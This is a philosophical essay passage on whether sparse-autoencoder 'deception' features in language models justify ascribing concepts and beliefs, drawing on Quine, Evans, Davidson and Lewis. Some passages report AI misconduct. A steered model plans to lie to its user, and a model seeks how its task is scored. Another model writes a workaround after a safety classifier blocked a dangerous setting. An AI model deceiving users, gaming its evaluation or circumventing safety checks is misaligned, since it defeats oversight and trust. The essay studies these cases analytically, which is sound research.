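# Indeterminacy of interpretation and the ascription of concepts and beliefs to AI from internal features

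## How a pattern inside a model comes to be called "deception"

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal representations and computations to explain what the network does. It is needed because developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Researchers divide a network's internal activity into units called features and give many of them names from ordinary language, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", "sadness" or "deception". People then reason from these names to claims about what a model represents, believes or intends. Philosophers have long debated this kind of reasoning about humans. W. V. Quine argued that all the facts about a speaker may leave several incompatible translations equally good, and the same could be true of names for features.

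In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) presented features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized language model. It listed ten of them under the heading "Deception and social manipulation". One, number 25989927 in a set of about 34 million, has the description "Descriptions of people fooling, tricking, or deceiving others". Claude wrote most of the descriptions in the list and people wrote the rest. The heading was applied broadly, since the list also includes a feature for text that expresses an opinion and another for expressions of empathy.

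We learn from such a description at least that a certain pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet tends to be strong when the text describes people deceiving one another. A bolder reader would add that the model has a concept of deception, or even that it is deceiving somebody whenever the pattern appears. Templeton and colleagues warn against that last inference, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. Researchers have nonetheless based arguments on such labels. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes an experiment that strengthened and suppressed "deception- and roleplay-related" features in Llama 3.3 70B to test whether the model's reports of experience are mere roleplay. The result bears on that question only if the features are labeled correctly.

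### Activation vectors, superposition and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer, each unit holds a number for the current token, and the list of these numbers is the activation vector. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a very small model in which the list has 512 entries. In large commercial models it has thousands. One can picture the list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry.

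The simplest way to interpret such a vector, finding out what each unit stands for, mostly fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the small model, for example, responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to fetch web pages) and Korean text.

The favoured explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. A space of 512 dimensions has room for at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are almost perpendicular. Features whose directions are not exactly perpendicular interfere with each other. If two directions of unit length have a dot product of 0.1, an activity of 5 along one shows up as an activity of 0.5 along the other.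 *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), a philosophical discussion, also makes the point that activating one feature activates others to a lesser extent. Superposition works as long as few features are active at once.

Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to several features. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with a single neuron, either on or off, and four equally frequent, mutually exclusive features A, B, C and D, each of which predicts its own next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the prediction is perfect in a quarter of cases and spreads evenly over three tokens in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the prediction always spreads evenly over two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two features, even though nothing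 is in superposition.

Directions may be a better place to look for concepts than single units. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) break this into the claims that adding vectors combines the concepts they represent and that a vector's length gives the concept's intensity. If so, the activation vector for a word in a story about a fraudulent bridge sale would be roughly the sum of a long vector for deception, a shorter one for bridges, and others for grammar and genre. Sharkey and colleagues report that the strong version of the hypothesis, that all concepts are represented this way, is false for some models, while the success of methods that assume directions supports the weak version, that some concepts are.

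The word "feature" is ambiguous. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four uses: a neuron, a direction, an element of a learned dictionary, and a node in a circuit (a group of components that carry out a computation). *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a different ambiguity, between the vehicle of a representation (the pattern inside the network) and its content (what the pattern represents). "Deception feature" can mean a direction in activation space or a property of a text, and anyone who switches between these meanings assumes that the direction represents the property. In the neutral sense, a feature is a direction or other pattern that an analyst treats as one unit, whether or not it represents anything.

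### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Suppose that each activation vector really is a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock. Nobody knows the stock in advance, so researchers train a second, small network to find one. This is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature activations, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results to rebuild x. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the two halves are:

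fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i, dᵢ is its direction and x̂ is the rebuilt vector. Training sets the values of wᵢ, cᵢ, b and dᵢ, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The aim of training is to make this loss small on average over many activation vectors:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The reconstruction term, ‖x − x̂‖², is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The sparsity term penalizes all feature activity, which pushes the autoencoder to rebuild each vector from few active features. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, training could avoid the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate. The researchers choose λ, which sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Templeton and colleagues used 5.

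They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructed activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. Roughly 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Reconstruction errors can matter a good deal. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test on OpenAI's GPT-4 in which researchers replaced activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features. The altered model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

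Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few parts. Neither term of the loss measures whether those parts make sense to people, but empirically many of them do. In one comparison by Templeton and colleagues, a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rated randomly chosen features as significantly more interpretable on average than randomly chosen neurons. Other sets of parts could also serve, since SAE features do not form a unique decomposition of a model's activity, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026).

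### From a direction to an attitude

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into decomposition, description and validation. Claiming that a model believes something or deceives someone adds a fourth step. Researchers usually choose a feature basis, label a feature, test the label by intervention, and then ascribe an attitude to the model.

An SAE dictionary is one choice of basis. Analysts who already have a concept in mind can instead train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from activation vectors alone whether, for example, the input sentence is true. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, and a linear probe also supplies a direction. But the analyst picks the categories beforehand and may pick the wrong ones. Templeton and colleagues recount that researchers studying a model of the board game Othello first looked for a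 representation of black and white pieces, but the model turned out to represent whether a piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one description into the other, yet only the description by player corresponded to directions in activation space.

An analyst labels a feature by collecting the passages on which it is most active and looking for what they share. Because there can be thousands or millions of features, a language model often does this instead, as Hussein, Raval and colleagues explain in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The resulting labels can be only loosely related to the concept under which researchers then group them. For example, the ten most frequent deception features in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026), which uses a method closely related to the SAE,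 include "Negation and inability" and "data privacy".

Steering is the usual intervention test. The experimenter adds a feature's direction to the model's activations, or clamps the feature at a chosen value, and lets the remaining layers run. Templeton and colleagues split each activation vector into the SAE's reconstruction and the remaining error, then changed one feature in the reconstruction and left the error alone. They typically had to set the feature outside its natural range to get interesting effects, but a hundred times its observed maximum usually produced nonsense. When they set a secrecy feature to five times its maximum, the model used a space for working notes to write a plan to lie to the user and keep a secret. This result shows that the feature affects the output. Hu and colleagues distinguish this causal relevance from causal role, because the same effect may be consistent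 with different accounts of what a component does.

The step to an attitude is an inference from what is active in the model to what the model thinks or wants. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report from April 2026, gives a recent example. The researchers matched SAE features to concepts fixed in advance, including deception, and flagged training transcripts in which a feature reached an unusually high value. They then discarded groups of cases in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. They needed this filter because a feature with a name like "strategic manipulation" can be active without any manipulation by the model. In one of the remaining transcripts, that feature was active while the model searched the file system for files on how its task would be scored.

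In another case from the same document, a safety classifier had blocked a dangerous permission setting, and features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active as the model wrote a workaround. Anthropic interpreted these features as tracking the model's circumvention of a check, but not as a sign that the model thought this was wrong. The labels therefore didn't settle the model's attitude to its own action. That attitude is essential to deception, because the standard philosophical definition, which Williams and colleagues cite, is intentionally causing someone to have a false belief.

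### Features, concepts, propositions and attitudes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes features, concepts, propositions and propositional attitudes. He uses "feature" as the neutral word for whatever an interpretable SAE unit corresponds to. A concept, such as *cat* or *Golden Gate Bridge*, often corresponds to a thing in the world or a category of things. Concepts combine into propositions, such as that the Golden Gate Bridge is large, which can be true or false. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition. For example, a person can believe that it will rain, want it to rain, or suppose for the sake of argument that it will.

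A feature need not correspond to a concept. In Chalmers's example, a model can flatter its users without activating a concept of sycophancy, or even having one, just as a person can be vain without thinking about vanity. A "sycophancy" feature might therefore mark a disposition or a character trait. It might also be part of an explicit goal of being sycophantic, and Chalmers finds the published results unclear on this. Templeton and colleagues report evidence that fits both a concept of flattery and a disposition to flatter, and the two readings are compatible. The passages that most activate their "sycophantic praise" feature show characters flattering somebody, which fits a concept. When they strengthened the feature, the model gushed over a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", which fits a disposition.

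Knowing which concepts are active does not settle which proposition the system represents. Chalmers points out that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. An SAE gives the active features and their strengths, but not how they combine. Active features for deceiving and for the user would fit a thought of deceiving the user, a thought of not deceiving the user, or a suspicion that the user is deceptive. Some work tries to recover this missing structure. Chalmers describes probes that detect which name and which country a model has bound together, so an analyst can tell that the model represents Greg as living in Italy, not merely that it represents both Greg and Italy. He considers this suggestive but far from a general method.

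Knowing which proposition a system represents does not settle what attitude the system takes towards it. A system that represents a war as having broken out may be recording a fact, pursuing a goal or working through a hypothetical, and each would affect what it does next very differently. For Chalmers, none of this depends on whether AI systems have minds. He allows for generalised attitudes, which even a thermostat can have when it registers 60 degrees and aims at 70. This looser standard still leaves a gap between feature and attitude, because someone has to say which proposition is represented and whether the system treats it as a fact or as a target.

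In 2023, Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact. They didn't take a side, though finding similar features in different models inclined them to think that features exist beyond any single model. Some later writing is less reserved. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which presents a method for turning activation vectors into text, describes activations as encoding the model's thoughts, though it also grants that the outputs of tools such as SAEs "don't speak for themselves".

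An analyst has to interpret the model's features. When the analyst calls feature 25989927 a deception feature, the feature's activity and its effects on the output come from the model, but the dictionary size, the sparsity penalty, the test passages and the word "deception" come from the analyst and the analyst's tools. Do the model's own workings determine that the feature represents deception, or is this one way of classifying those workings when another would do as well?

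## Quine's argument that the facts may not fix a translation

Quine (1960) raised the same kind of question about human speakers in *Word and Object*. He imagined a linguist translating the language of a people with whom no outsider has had contact. With no interpreter, dictionary or related language to go by, the linguist can observe only what happens around the speakers and how they respond. Quine called this task radical translation. The linguist produces a translation manual, made up of a dictionary and a grammar, that gives an English sentence for every sentence of the foreign language. Quine held that two linguists could write manuals that both fit everything the speakers would say in any situation, yet give incompatible translations of countless sentences.

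*On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation* (2005) separates Quine's thesis into two claims. The first is that several conflicting translations fit all the observable data, and the second is that no fact makes any one of them correct. One can accept the first and reject the second, and much of the dispute is about whether Quine was justified in inferring the second from the first.

### Stimulus meaning and "gavagai"

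A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist tentatively translates this as "Rabbit". Listening isn't enough to test the translation. Suppose that three foreign sentences mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". A speaker who volunteers the one for "Rabbit" doesn't volunteer the other two at the same moment, so the linguist can't learn by listening that the speaker would also have agreed to "Animal". The linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and note whether the speaker assents, dissents or does neither. Recognising assent also takes some guesswork. If the answers are "Evet" and "Yok", the linguist can repeat the speakers' own remarks back to them and take the word that usually follows as "yes".

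Quine used these answers to define a kind of meaning that does not depend on ideas in anyone's mind. The affirmative stimulus meaning of a sentence, for one speaker at one time, is the class of all stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to it. A stimulation s belongs to this class if, for some other stimulation s′, the speaker would dissent when asked after s′ and then assent when asked again after s. The change of answer shows that s prompted the assent. The negative stimulus meaning is the same with assent and dissent swapped, and the stimulus meaning is the pair. By a stimulation Quine meant something like a pattern of light reaching the eyes over a short period, not the rabbit itself, because a good enough fake would prompt the same answer.

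As one-word sentences, "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have roughly the same stimulus meaning. The match is imperfect because a speaker who saw rabbits nearby an hour ago may assent to "Gavagai" on glimpsing a movement in the grass, when the linguist would not assent to "Rabbit". The linguist has to generalise from a sample, and so may be wrong about whether the stimulus meanings match, but there is a fact about whether they do.

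The harder problem is what the term "gavagai" applies to. Besides rabbits, the obvious answer, it could apply to brief stages in a rabbit's life or to undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear that is still on the animal, since these are present whenever a rabbit is. It might even name rabbithood, or the single scattered object made up of all the rabbits in the world. The same stimulations would prompt assent on every one of these readings. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a stage of a rabbit and to a part of one.

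Questions about identity do not settle whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or to stages of rabbits, because the answers depend on how the linguist translates the foreign expression for "is the same as". Suppose the linguist points to a rabbit in the morning and to the same rabbit at noon, asks whether this gavagai is the same as that one, and gets a yes. This seems to rule out stages, since the morning and noon stages are different. But a rival linguist can translate the expression as "is a stage of the same animal as", which makes yes the expected answer if gavagais are stages. Similarly, if speakers say that there is one gavagai in the field, the rival can take their number word to count the animals to which the stages belong. Any evidence against the odd translation of "gavagai" depends on how one translates some other word, and the rival can change that translation too.

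Quine called these word-by-word translations analytical hypotheses. Without them, the linguist can still match observation sentences such as "Gavagai" by their stimulus meanings, and can identify words for "not", "and" and "or" from how they affect assent. For example, a word for "not" turns a short sentence that speakers accept into one that they reject. The linguist can also find sentences that speakers accept whatever happens, and sentences that have the same stimulus meaning for a given speaker. For most of the manual, however, the linguist goes beyond this and projects the habits of English onto the foreign language. Quine did not write out a complete rival manual. He said that this would mean repeating the whole work of translation, and that the nature of the evidence was enough to show that rivals were possible.

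### Evans on how words combine

Gareth Evans argued in *Identity and Predication* (1975) that such adjustments fail once we consider how a predicate combines with other words. In a language with a word that seems to mean "white", speakers might assent to "white gavagai" when they see a white rabbit, and dissent when they see a brown rabbit with one white foot. If "gavagai" applied to undetached rabbit parts and "white" to white things, they should assent in the second case too, because the foot is a white rabbit part.

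The rival can reply that "white" means "part of a white animal". This works for "white gavagai", but speakers also use "white" with their term for tails, and they don't call the brown tail of a white rabbit a "white tail", even though it is part of a white animal. The rival now needs "white" to mean one thing beside "gavagai" and another beside "tail". Evans holds that the point of saying words refer to things is to explain how speakers understand new combinations of familiar words. A theory explains this if "white" makes the same contribution everywhere, but not if it needs a separate rule for each combination.

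In *Gavagai again*, Williams (2007) mentions similar counterexamples by Jerry Fodor and repairs by Crispin Wright, and complains that this literature lacks detail. The detail matters because it is hard to judge how bad the odd translations are until somebody has written them out. Adjusting the translation of individual words is easy to imagine, but it may be hard to carry the adjustments through a whole language.

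Quine (1970), in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, had already discussed attempts to settle the reference of "gavagai" by clever questioning. He granted that such methods might show which analytical hypotheses work out most naturally. But he saw no real issue between saying that the choice had then never been open and saying that it was open and the linguist had found a practical reason for choosing. Evans has a good answer to this, because in other sciences, when a theory explains more, we normally take that as a reason to think it true. Evans seems to have the stronger case, at least for stages and parts.

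### Changing what every word refers to at once

Evans's objection works because the rival translation changes the reference of only a few words, which disturbs how they combine with the rest. Quine developed another argument in *Ontological Relativity* (1968) and later work, in which the reference of every word changes together. It uses a proxy function, a rule that assigns each object a proxy, with no two objects sharing one. *Ontological relativity II* (2019), a lecture handout, gives the example of mapping each object to the world minus that object. "Harry" then refers to the world minus Harry, and "is tall" applies to anything that is the world minus a tall thing, so "Harry is tall" is still true.

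To state this generally, let D be the set of objects under discussion, and let I be the usual interpretation. It assigns an object I(a) to each name a, a set of objects I(F) to each predicate F, and a set of ordered pairs I(R) to each relation word R. Let φ be a one-to-one map from D onto itself. We can define a new interpretation J:

J(a) = φ(I(a))

J(F) = {φ(x) : x ∈ I(F)}

J(R) = {⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩ : ⟨x, y⟩ ∈ I(R)}

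The sentence "a is F" is true under J if φ(I(a)) is in J(F). Because φ never maps two objects to the same object, this happens exactly when I(a) is in I(F), which is when the sentence is true under I. The same reasoning covers relations, and it covers identity because φ(x) = φ(y) exactly when x = y. Sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" keep their truth values because their parts do. "Everything is F" keeps its truth value because φ reaches every object in D, so F applies to everything under J exactly when it does under I. Every sentence of the language therefore has the same truth value under J as under I.

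A small example has three objects: a rabbit called Flop, a fox called Rusty and a hen called Peg. The rabbit and the fox are furry, and the fox chases the other two. The function φ maps the rabbit to the fox, the fox to the hen and the hen to the rabbit.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Flop" | the rabbit | the fox |
| "Rusty" | the fox | the hen |
| "Peg" | the hen | the rabbit |
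| "is furry" | applies to the rabbit and the fox | applies to the fox and the hen |
| "chases" | holds from fox to rabbit and from fox to hen | holds from hen to fox and from hen to rabbit |

"Flop is furry" is true on the usual interpretation. On the new one it is about the fox, and it is still true because the new "is furry" applies to the fox. "Peg is furry" is still false, because "Peg" now refers to the rabbit and the new "is furry" does not apply to the rabbit. "Rusty chases Flop" is now about the hen and the fox, and it is still true. "Everything furry chases something" was false because the rabbit chases nothing. It is still false, because the fox does not stand in the new "chases" relation to anything.

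Words can be reinterpreted so that a sentence keeps its truth value in every possible situation, not only the actual one. Hilary Putnam showed this in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) with the sentence "A cat is on a mat". Where some cat is on some mat and some cherry is on some tree, as is actually the case, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. Where some cat is on some mat but no cherry is on any tree, the words refer to cats and mats as usual. Where no cat is on any mat, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to quarks, since no cherry is on a quark. The word "on" keeps its normal meaning throughout. The reinterpreted sentence is true in exactly the same possible situations as the original, although "cat" in the actual world refers to cherries.

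Evans's test with white tails doesn't rule out a proxy function. Under φ, "white" applies to the proxies of white things and "tail" to the proxies of tails, so together they apply to exactly the proxies of white tails. Each word makes a constant contribution, and every combination applies to the right proxies. Excluding the new interpretation requires a further condition on reference, such as David Lewis's proposal that words should refer to reasonably natural kinds of things. Without such a condition, the use of whole sentences doesn't settle what their words refer to. Quine concluded that questions about reference make sense only within a language that we already use. *Quine's Indeterminacy* (George 2014) takes this to mean that, on Quine's view, saying what a foreign term denotes is only choosing a manual of translation.

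### Why whole sentences need another argument

The result about proxies supports the inscrutability of reference, the thesis that one can systematically reassign the referents of terms without changing which sentences are true. It does not show that the translation of whole sentences is indeterminate. Two linguists who disagree only about proxies disagree about which objects make a foreign sentence true, but they agree on when it is true, so neither attributes a false belief to a speaker where the other attributes a true one.

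Quine complained that readers had taken "gavagai" to be the basis of his doctrine that the translation of sentences is indeterminate. He said it was at best an example of the inscrutability of terms. As a sentence, "Gavagai" has only one translation, give or take sentences with the same stimulus meaning. He also gave an example from a real language, Japanese, in which the translation of the whole is settled even though the reference of one term is open. A Japanese phrase for five oxen has a number word, a classifier used for animals, and a third word. The classifier can be read as part of the number, so that the third word means "ox", or as roughly "head of", so that the third word means "cattle". The whole phrase means that there are five oxen on either reading.

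Quine's main argument about sentences starts from physics. Many people accept that two physical theories, A and B, could contradict each other and still agree with all possible observations. Suppose we are translating a foreign physicist. We can match the physicist's observation sentences with ours by their stimulus meanings. To translate the theoretical sentences we need analytical hypotheses, which ultimately rest on a match between the observation sentences implied by the physicist's theoretical sentences and those implied by our translations. But if all possible observations leave us free to choose between A and B for ourselves, they also leave us free to translate the physicist as believing either one.

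Simplicity may help us choose which theory to attribute to the physicist. Attributing B might require much shorter translations than attributing A, or both might be so cumbersome that we should attribute some third theory, or no coherent theory at all. Quine thought it also possible that A and B would work about equally well, with awkward translations at different points. New experiments could not then decide between them, because both theories fit every observation. Asking the physicist wouldn't help either, because we would have to translate the answers, and they would fit A under one manual and B under the other. We would therefore attribute whichever theory we happened to think of first.

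How far this argument reaches depends on how much of our own theory we think observation leaves open. Someone who thinks it leaves open only the most speculative physics need accept indeterminacy only for sentences about that physics. Quine thought it also leaves open what we say about ordinary traits of ordinary bodies, so he thought translation was indeterminate there too. He called this line of argument "pressing from above", and arguments that start from the inscrutability of terms "pressing from below".

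Gilbert Harman used an example from arithmetic, which Quine discusses, to try to extend indeterminacy from terms to whole sentences. Set theory can represent numbers in several ways. John von Neumann made each number the set of all smaller numbers, and Ernst Zermelo made each number after zero the set whose only member is the number before it. The sentence "3 is a member of 5" is true on von Neumann's scheme and false on Zermelo's, although both give the same ordinary arithmetic. The schemes therefore disagree about the truth of a whole sentence, but nobody would have thought that sentence meaningful before choosing a scheme. Clear examples from ordinary talk are much harder to find. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* treats indeterminacy as a matter of degree and concludes that the degree is probably not very high, which seems a fair reading of the evidence so far.

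### Chomsky's objection

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that Quine had shown no difference between translation and physics. Every interesting theory goes beyond its evidence, but physicists don't conclude from this that there are no facts about electrons. If linguists may form tentative theories as physicists do, then the choice between translation manuals is an ordinary case of underdetermination, in which the evidence is too weak to show which rival is right. Chomsky closed by asking why this should "occasion any surprise or concern" (quoted in Quine 1968, *Replies*).

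Quine agreed that the evidence underdetermines both physics and translation, but said that the indeterminacy of translation was additional to this. Suppose we accept our current physics and take electrons and curved space-time to be real, even though some incompatible theory might have fitted the observations equally well. The truths about nature, including those nobody will ever observe, then settle which physical theory is right. But according to Quine, two incompatible translation manuals could both fit even "the whole truth about nature", so no fact would make one of them right rather than the other.

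This reply does distinguish underdetermination from indeterminacy, but whether translation is indeterminate depends on two further assumptions. The first is that the facts of natural science would have to settle any facts about meaning. A philosopher who thinks that facts about meaning are additional to the physical facts can reject this. The second is that the natural facts do not settle which manual is right, and the argument does not establish this. The case of the foreign physicist shows at most that behaviour and observation leave the choice open, but the natural facts also include facts about the speaker's brain. In a passage that Quine quotes, Chomsky says that language learners develop principles that determine the form and meaning of indefinitely many sentences. If such principles exist in the brain, they are among the natural facts and might favour one manual.

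Martin and Smith (1974) also attack the contrast between translation and other theories. They trace this kind of indeterminacy to the guesswork involved in going from observation to theory, and say that for Quine it affects all other kinds of theory too. On their reading, translation is not special in lacking facts to settle it.

### Whether looking inside the head would help

Quine accepted in his reply to Harman that beliefs are hypothetical states of the nervous system, and he told Chomsky that he welcomed elaborate innate mechanisms for language. But he gave several reasons for thinking that neural facts would not settle a translation, some better than others.

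In 1960, Quine wrote that it would be inappropriate to look deep into the subject's head "even if feasible". People learn a language from what others can observe, and individuals with different wiring can learn to use it in the same way. This is a good reason to leave the wiring out of an account of what a sentence means in a community, but a weaker reason to leave it out when we want to know what one person thinks, since the differences between individuals may be what we are looking for.

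He also considered whether a good enough brain scan of someone who grew up speaking both languages could reveal the correct manual. Quine granted that a sentence and its translation might correspond to the same neural condition in this person. But another bilingual could have different neural correlations, translate differently, and still speak each language exactly as the first one does. A scan would show how each bilingual translates, but not that either of them translates correctly. One could perhaps answer that both are right about their own meanings, and that the two mean different things. Quine would ask what this difference amounts to, given that nobody could detect it in how they use either language.

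Quine gives the most general reason in the 1970 paper, where he warns against thinking of the speaker as a black box with a hidden answer inside that more brain physiology might uncover. We can expect a difference in mechanism wherever two mental states really differ, but not for every difference that ordinary mental vocabulary lets us describe. "Believes A" and "believes B" might differ only in our description, though Quine does not show that this is so. If a physicist's brain turned out to track each quantity in theory A and nothing corresponding to the quantities distinctive of theory B, this would be a strong reason to attribute A. Whether brains are organised this way is an empirical question that nobody could check in 1970.

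Complete access to a subject's internal workings could therefore rule out some translations that behaviour leaves open. For example, it might show that a speaker uses the same internal state for "white" in "white gavagai" and "white tail", which would count against a manual that gives the word two meanings. It would not by itself rule out a proxy function, because reference relates internal states to things outside the subject, and a proxy function changes only which outside things those states are paired with. Someone who knew every neuron's state and every connection would still need a rule for saying that a given state refers to rabbits and not to their proxies. Researchers have this kind of access to artificial neural networks, where they can record every activation and change any of them.

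## How Davidson and Lewis narrow the choice of interpretation

Quine's linguist tried to match each foreign sentence with an English one. Donald Davidson and David Lewis took on a larger task, radical interpretation, in which the interpreter starts with no knowledge of what a subject means, believes or wants and has to work out all three. Meanings, beliefs and desires have to fit together, which gives the interpreter more grounds for choosing between interpretations. For example, a translation that matches everything a speaker would assent to may still give the speaker absurd beliefs, and this can be a reason to reject it.

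### Davidson's circle of belief and meaning

Davidson's interpreter begins with evidence about which sentences a speaker holds true and in what circumstances, as Gross explains in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*. Holding a sentence true is already a mental attitude rather than bare behaviour, but an interpreter can often tell that somebody holds a sentence true without knowing what it means. From this evidence the interpreter builds a theory of truth for the language, which is a finite set of rules about words and grammar that gives the conditions under which each sentence is true. A theory for German should imply that "Es regnet" is true when it is raining near the speaker.

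Suppose Kurt holds "Es regnet" true when and only when it is raining nearby. The obvious theory is that the sentence means that it is raining. On a rival theory, it means that the weather is dry, and Kurt is always wrong about the weather. Both theories fit the evidence, because whether Kurt holds a sentence true depends on both what it means and what he believes. If we knew either, we could work out the other, but we know neither at the start. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973) and "Belief and the Basis of Meaning" (1974), Davidson proposed to hold belief constant while solving for meaning. If we assume Kurt is mostly right about things like nearby rain, we can rule out the rival theory.

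This assumption is the principle of charity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides it into coherence, meaning that the subject's beliefs are mostly consistent with one another, and correspondence, meaning that they mostly agree with what the interpreter takes to be the facts. Charity still allows the subject to make mistakes. Kurt may take the noise of a garden sprinkler for rain, and we can recognise the mistake because he is right about so much else to do with rain.

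Davidson argued that the assumption is true as well as necessary, because a belief gets its subject matter from the many true beliefs around it. On his view, someone who was wrong about almost everything to do with rain would have beliefs about something else, or none, rather than false beliefs about rain. This is plausible for rain, but less so for subjects on which whole communities have been mostly wrong, such as the causes of disease.

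Even with charity, the sentences a speaker holds true may not be enough evidence to interpret the speaker. *Meaning, Truth and Interpretation* argues that Davidson's interpreter cannot succeed with such limited data. Davidson accepted that some indeterminacy would remain, and compared it to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius.

### Lewis's constraints on interpreting Karl

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) gave the interpreter far more data. The interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the charges of his particles, along with his history and what he would do in other circumstances. From these facts, the interpreter must work out Karl's beliefs and desires and the meanings of his sentences. Nobody could do this in practice. Lewis was asking "how do the facts determine these facts?", where "these facts" are the ones about Karl's beliefs, desires and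 meanings, and was not proposing a method of investigation. He assumed that two people who were physically alike in every respect, history included, could not differ in what they believe, want or mean, so if the physical facts don't settle an interpretation, nothing else does.

He proposed six constraints that a correct interpretation has to satisfy, at least approximately:

| Principle | What it requires |
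|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes what he ought to believe and wants what he ought to want, by our standards |
| Rationalization | Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for the way he moves and acts |
| Truthfulness | Karl wants to utter sentences only when they are true, and expects the same of the people he talks to |
| Generativity | A finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the truth conditions of Karl's sentences |
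| Manifestation | What Karl is disposed to say normally reveals what he believes, unless he has a reason for deception or secrecy |
| Triangle | Karl's beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours |

Charity allows Karl to disagree with us when his evidence differs from ours. If he has only ever seen white swans, we should take him to believe that all swans are white, although we know that some are black. Lewis suggests an improved version, which requires a single method of learning from evidence that would lead roughly from our evidence to our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to his. It also requires a single set of basic values that would yield our desires given our beliefs, and Karl's desires given his. The match is only approximate, because upbringing can affect how cautiously people generalise and what they like, such as raw eel.

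The constraints come from platitudes about how people work, which everyone knows. Lewis held that these platitudes implicitly define belief, desire and meaning, so a state counts as a belief if it roughly fits the role they give to beliefs. He excluded scientific discoveries that go beyond common sense, because an interpretation that relied on them would no longer be about belief in the ordinary sense.

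Lewis also thought Davidson relied too much on speech. In Lewis's preferred method, the interpreter first uses Rationalization and Charity to work out Karl's attitudes from all of Karl's behaviour and evidence, treating speech as just more behaviour. The interpreter then finds the meanings that make Karl truthful given those attitudes. Under this method, a defender of the rival theory about Kurt has to explain why Kurt takes an umbrella on days when he supposedly believes the weather is dry.

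Lewis granted two kinds of indeterminacy. First, without some further constraint, the truth conditions of whole sentences do not settle what the words in them refer to, as Quine's examples show. Second, when no interpretation satisfies every constraint perfectly, several compromises may be equally good. The confused desires of a compulsive thief are perhaps such a case. But he refused to accept that two interpretations could satisfy all the constraints perfectly and still disagree about beliefs, desires or the truth conditions of sentences. If somebody proved that the known constraints allowed this, he would conclude "that we have not yet found all the constraints".

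Lewis called this a credo, and the word seems right, because no example could count against it. It is supported mostly by our experience with people, since nobody has produced two complete and perfect rival interpretations of a person. That experience is little evidence about other systems. Even his claim that some interpretation will fit covered only human beings, and he allowed exceptions.

### Why "plus" does not mean "quus"

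Lewis had left room for further constraints, and he later adopted one. Some properties seem to mark real similarities between things, while others group things arbitrarily. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, contrast being negatively charged with being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. Lewis argued from 1983 that the more natural a property is, in the sense of marking real similarities, the better a candidate it is for what a word means. On the usual reading of Lewis, the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between making true the sentences that speakers accept and giving their words natural referents. Wolfgang Schwarz describes this reading but doubts that Lewis held the view.

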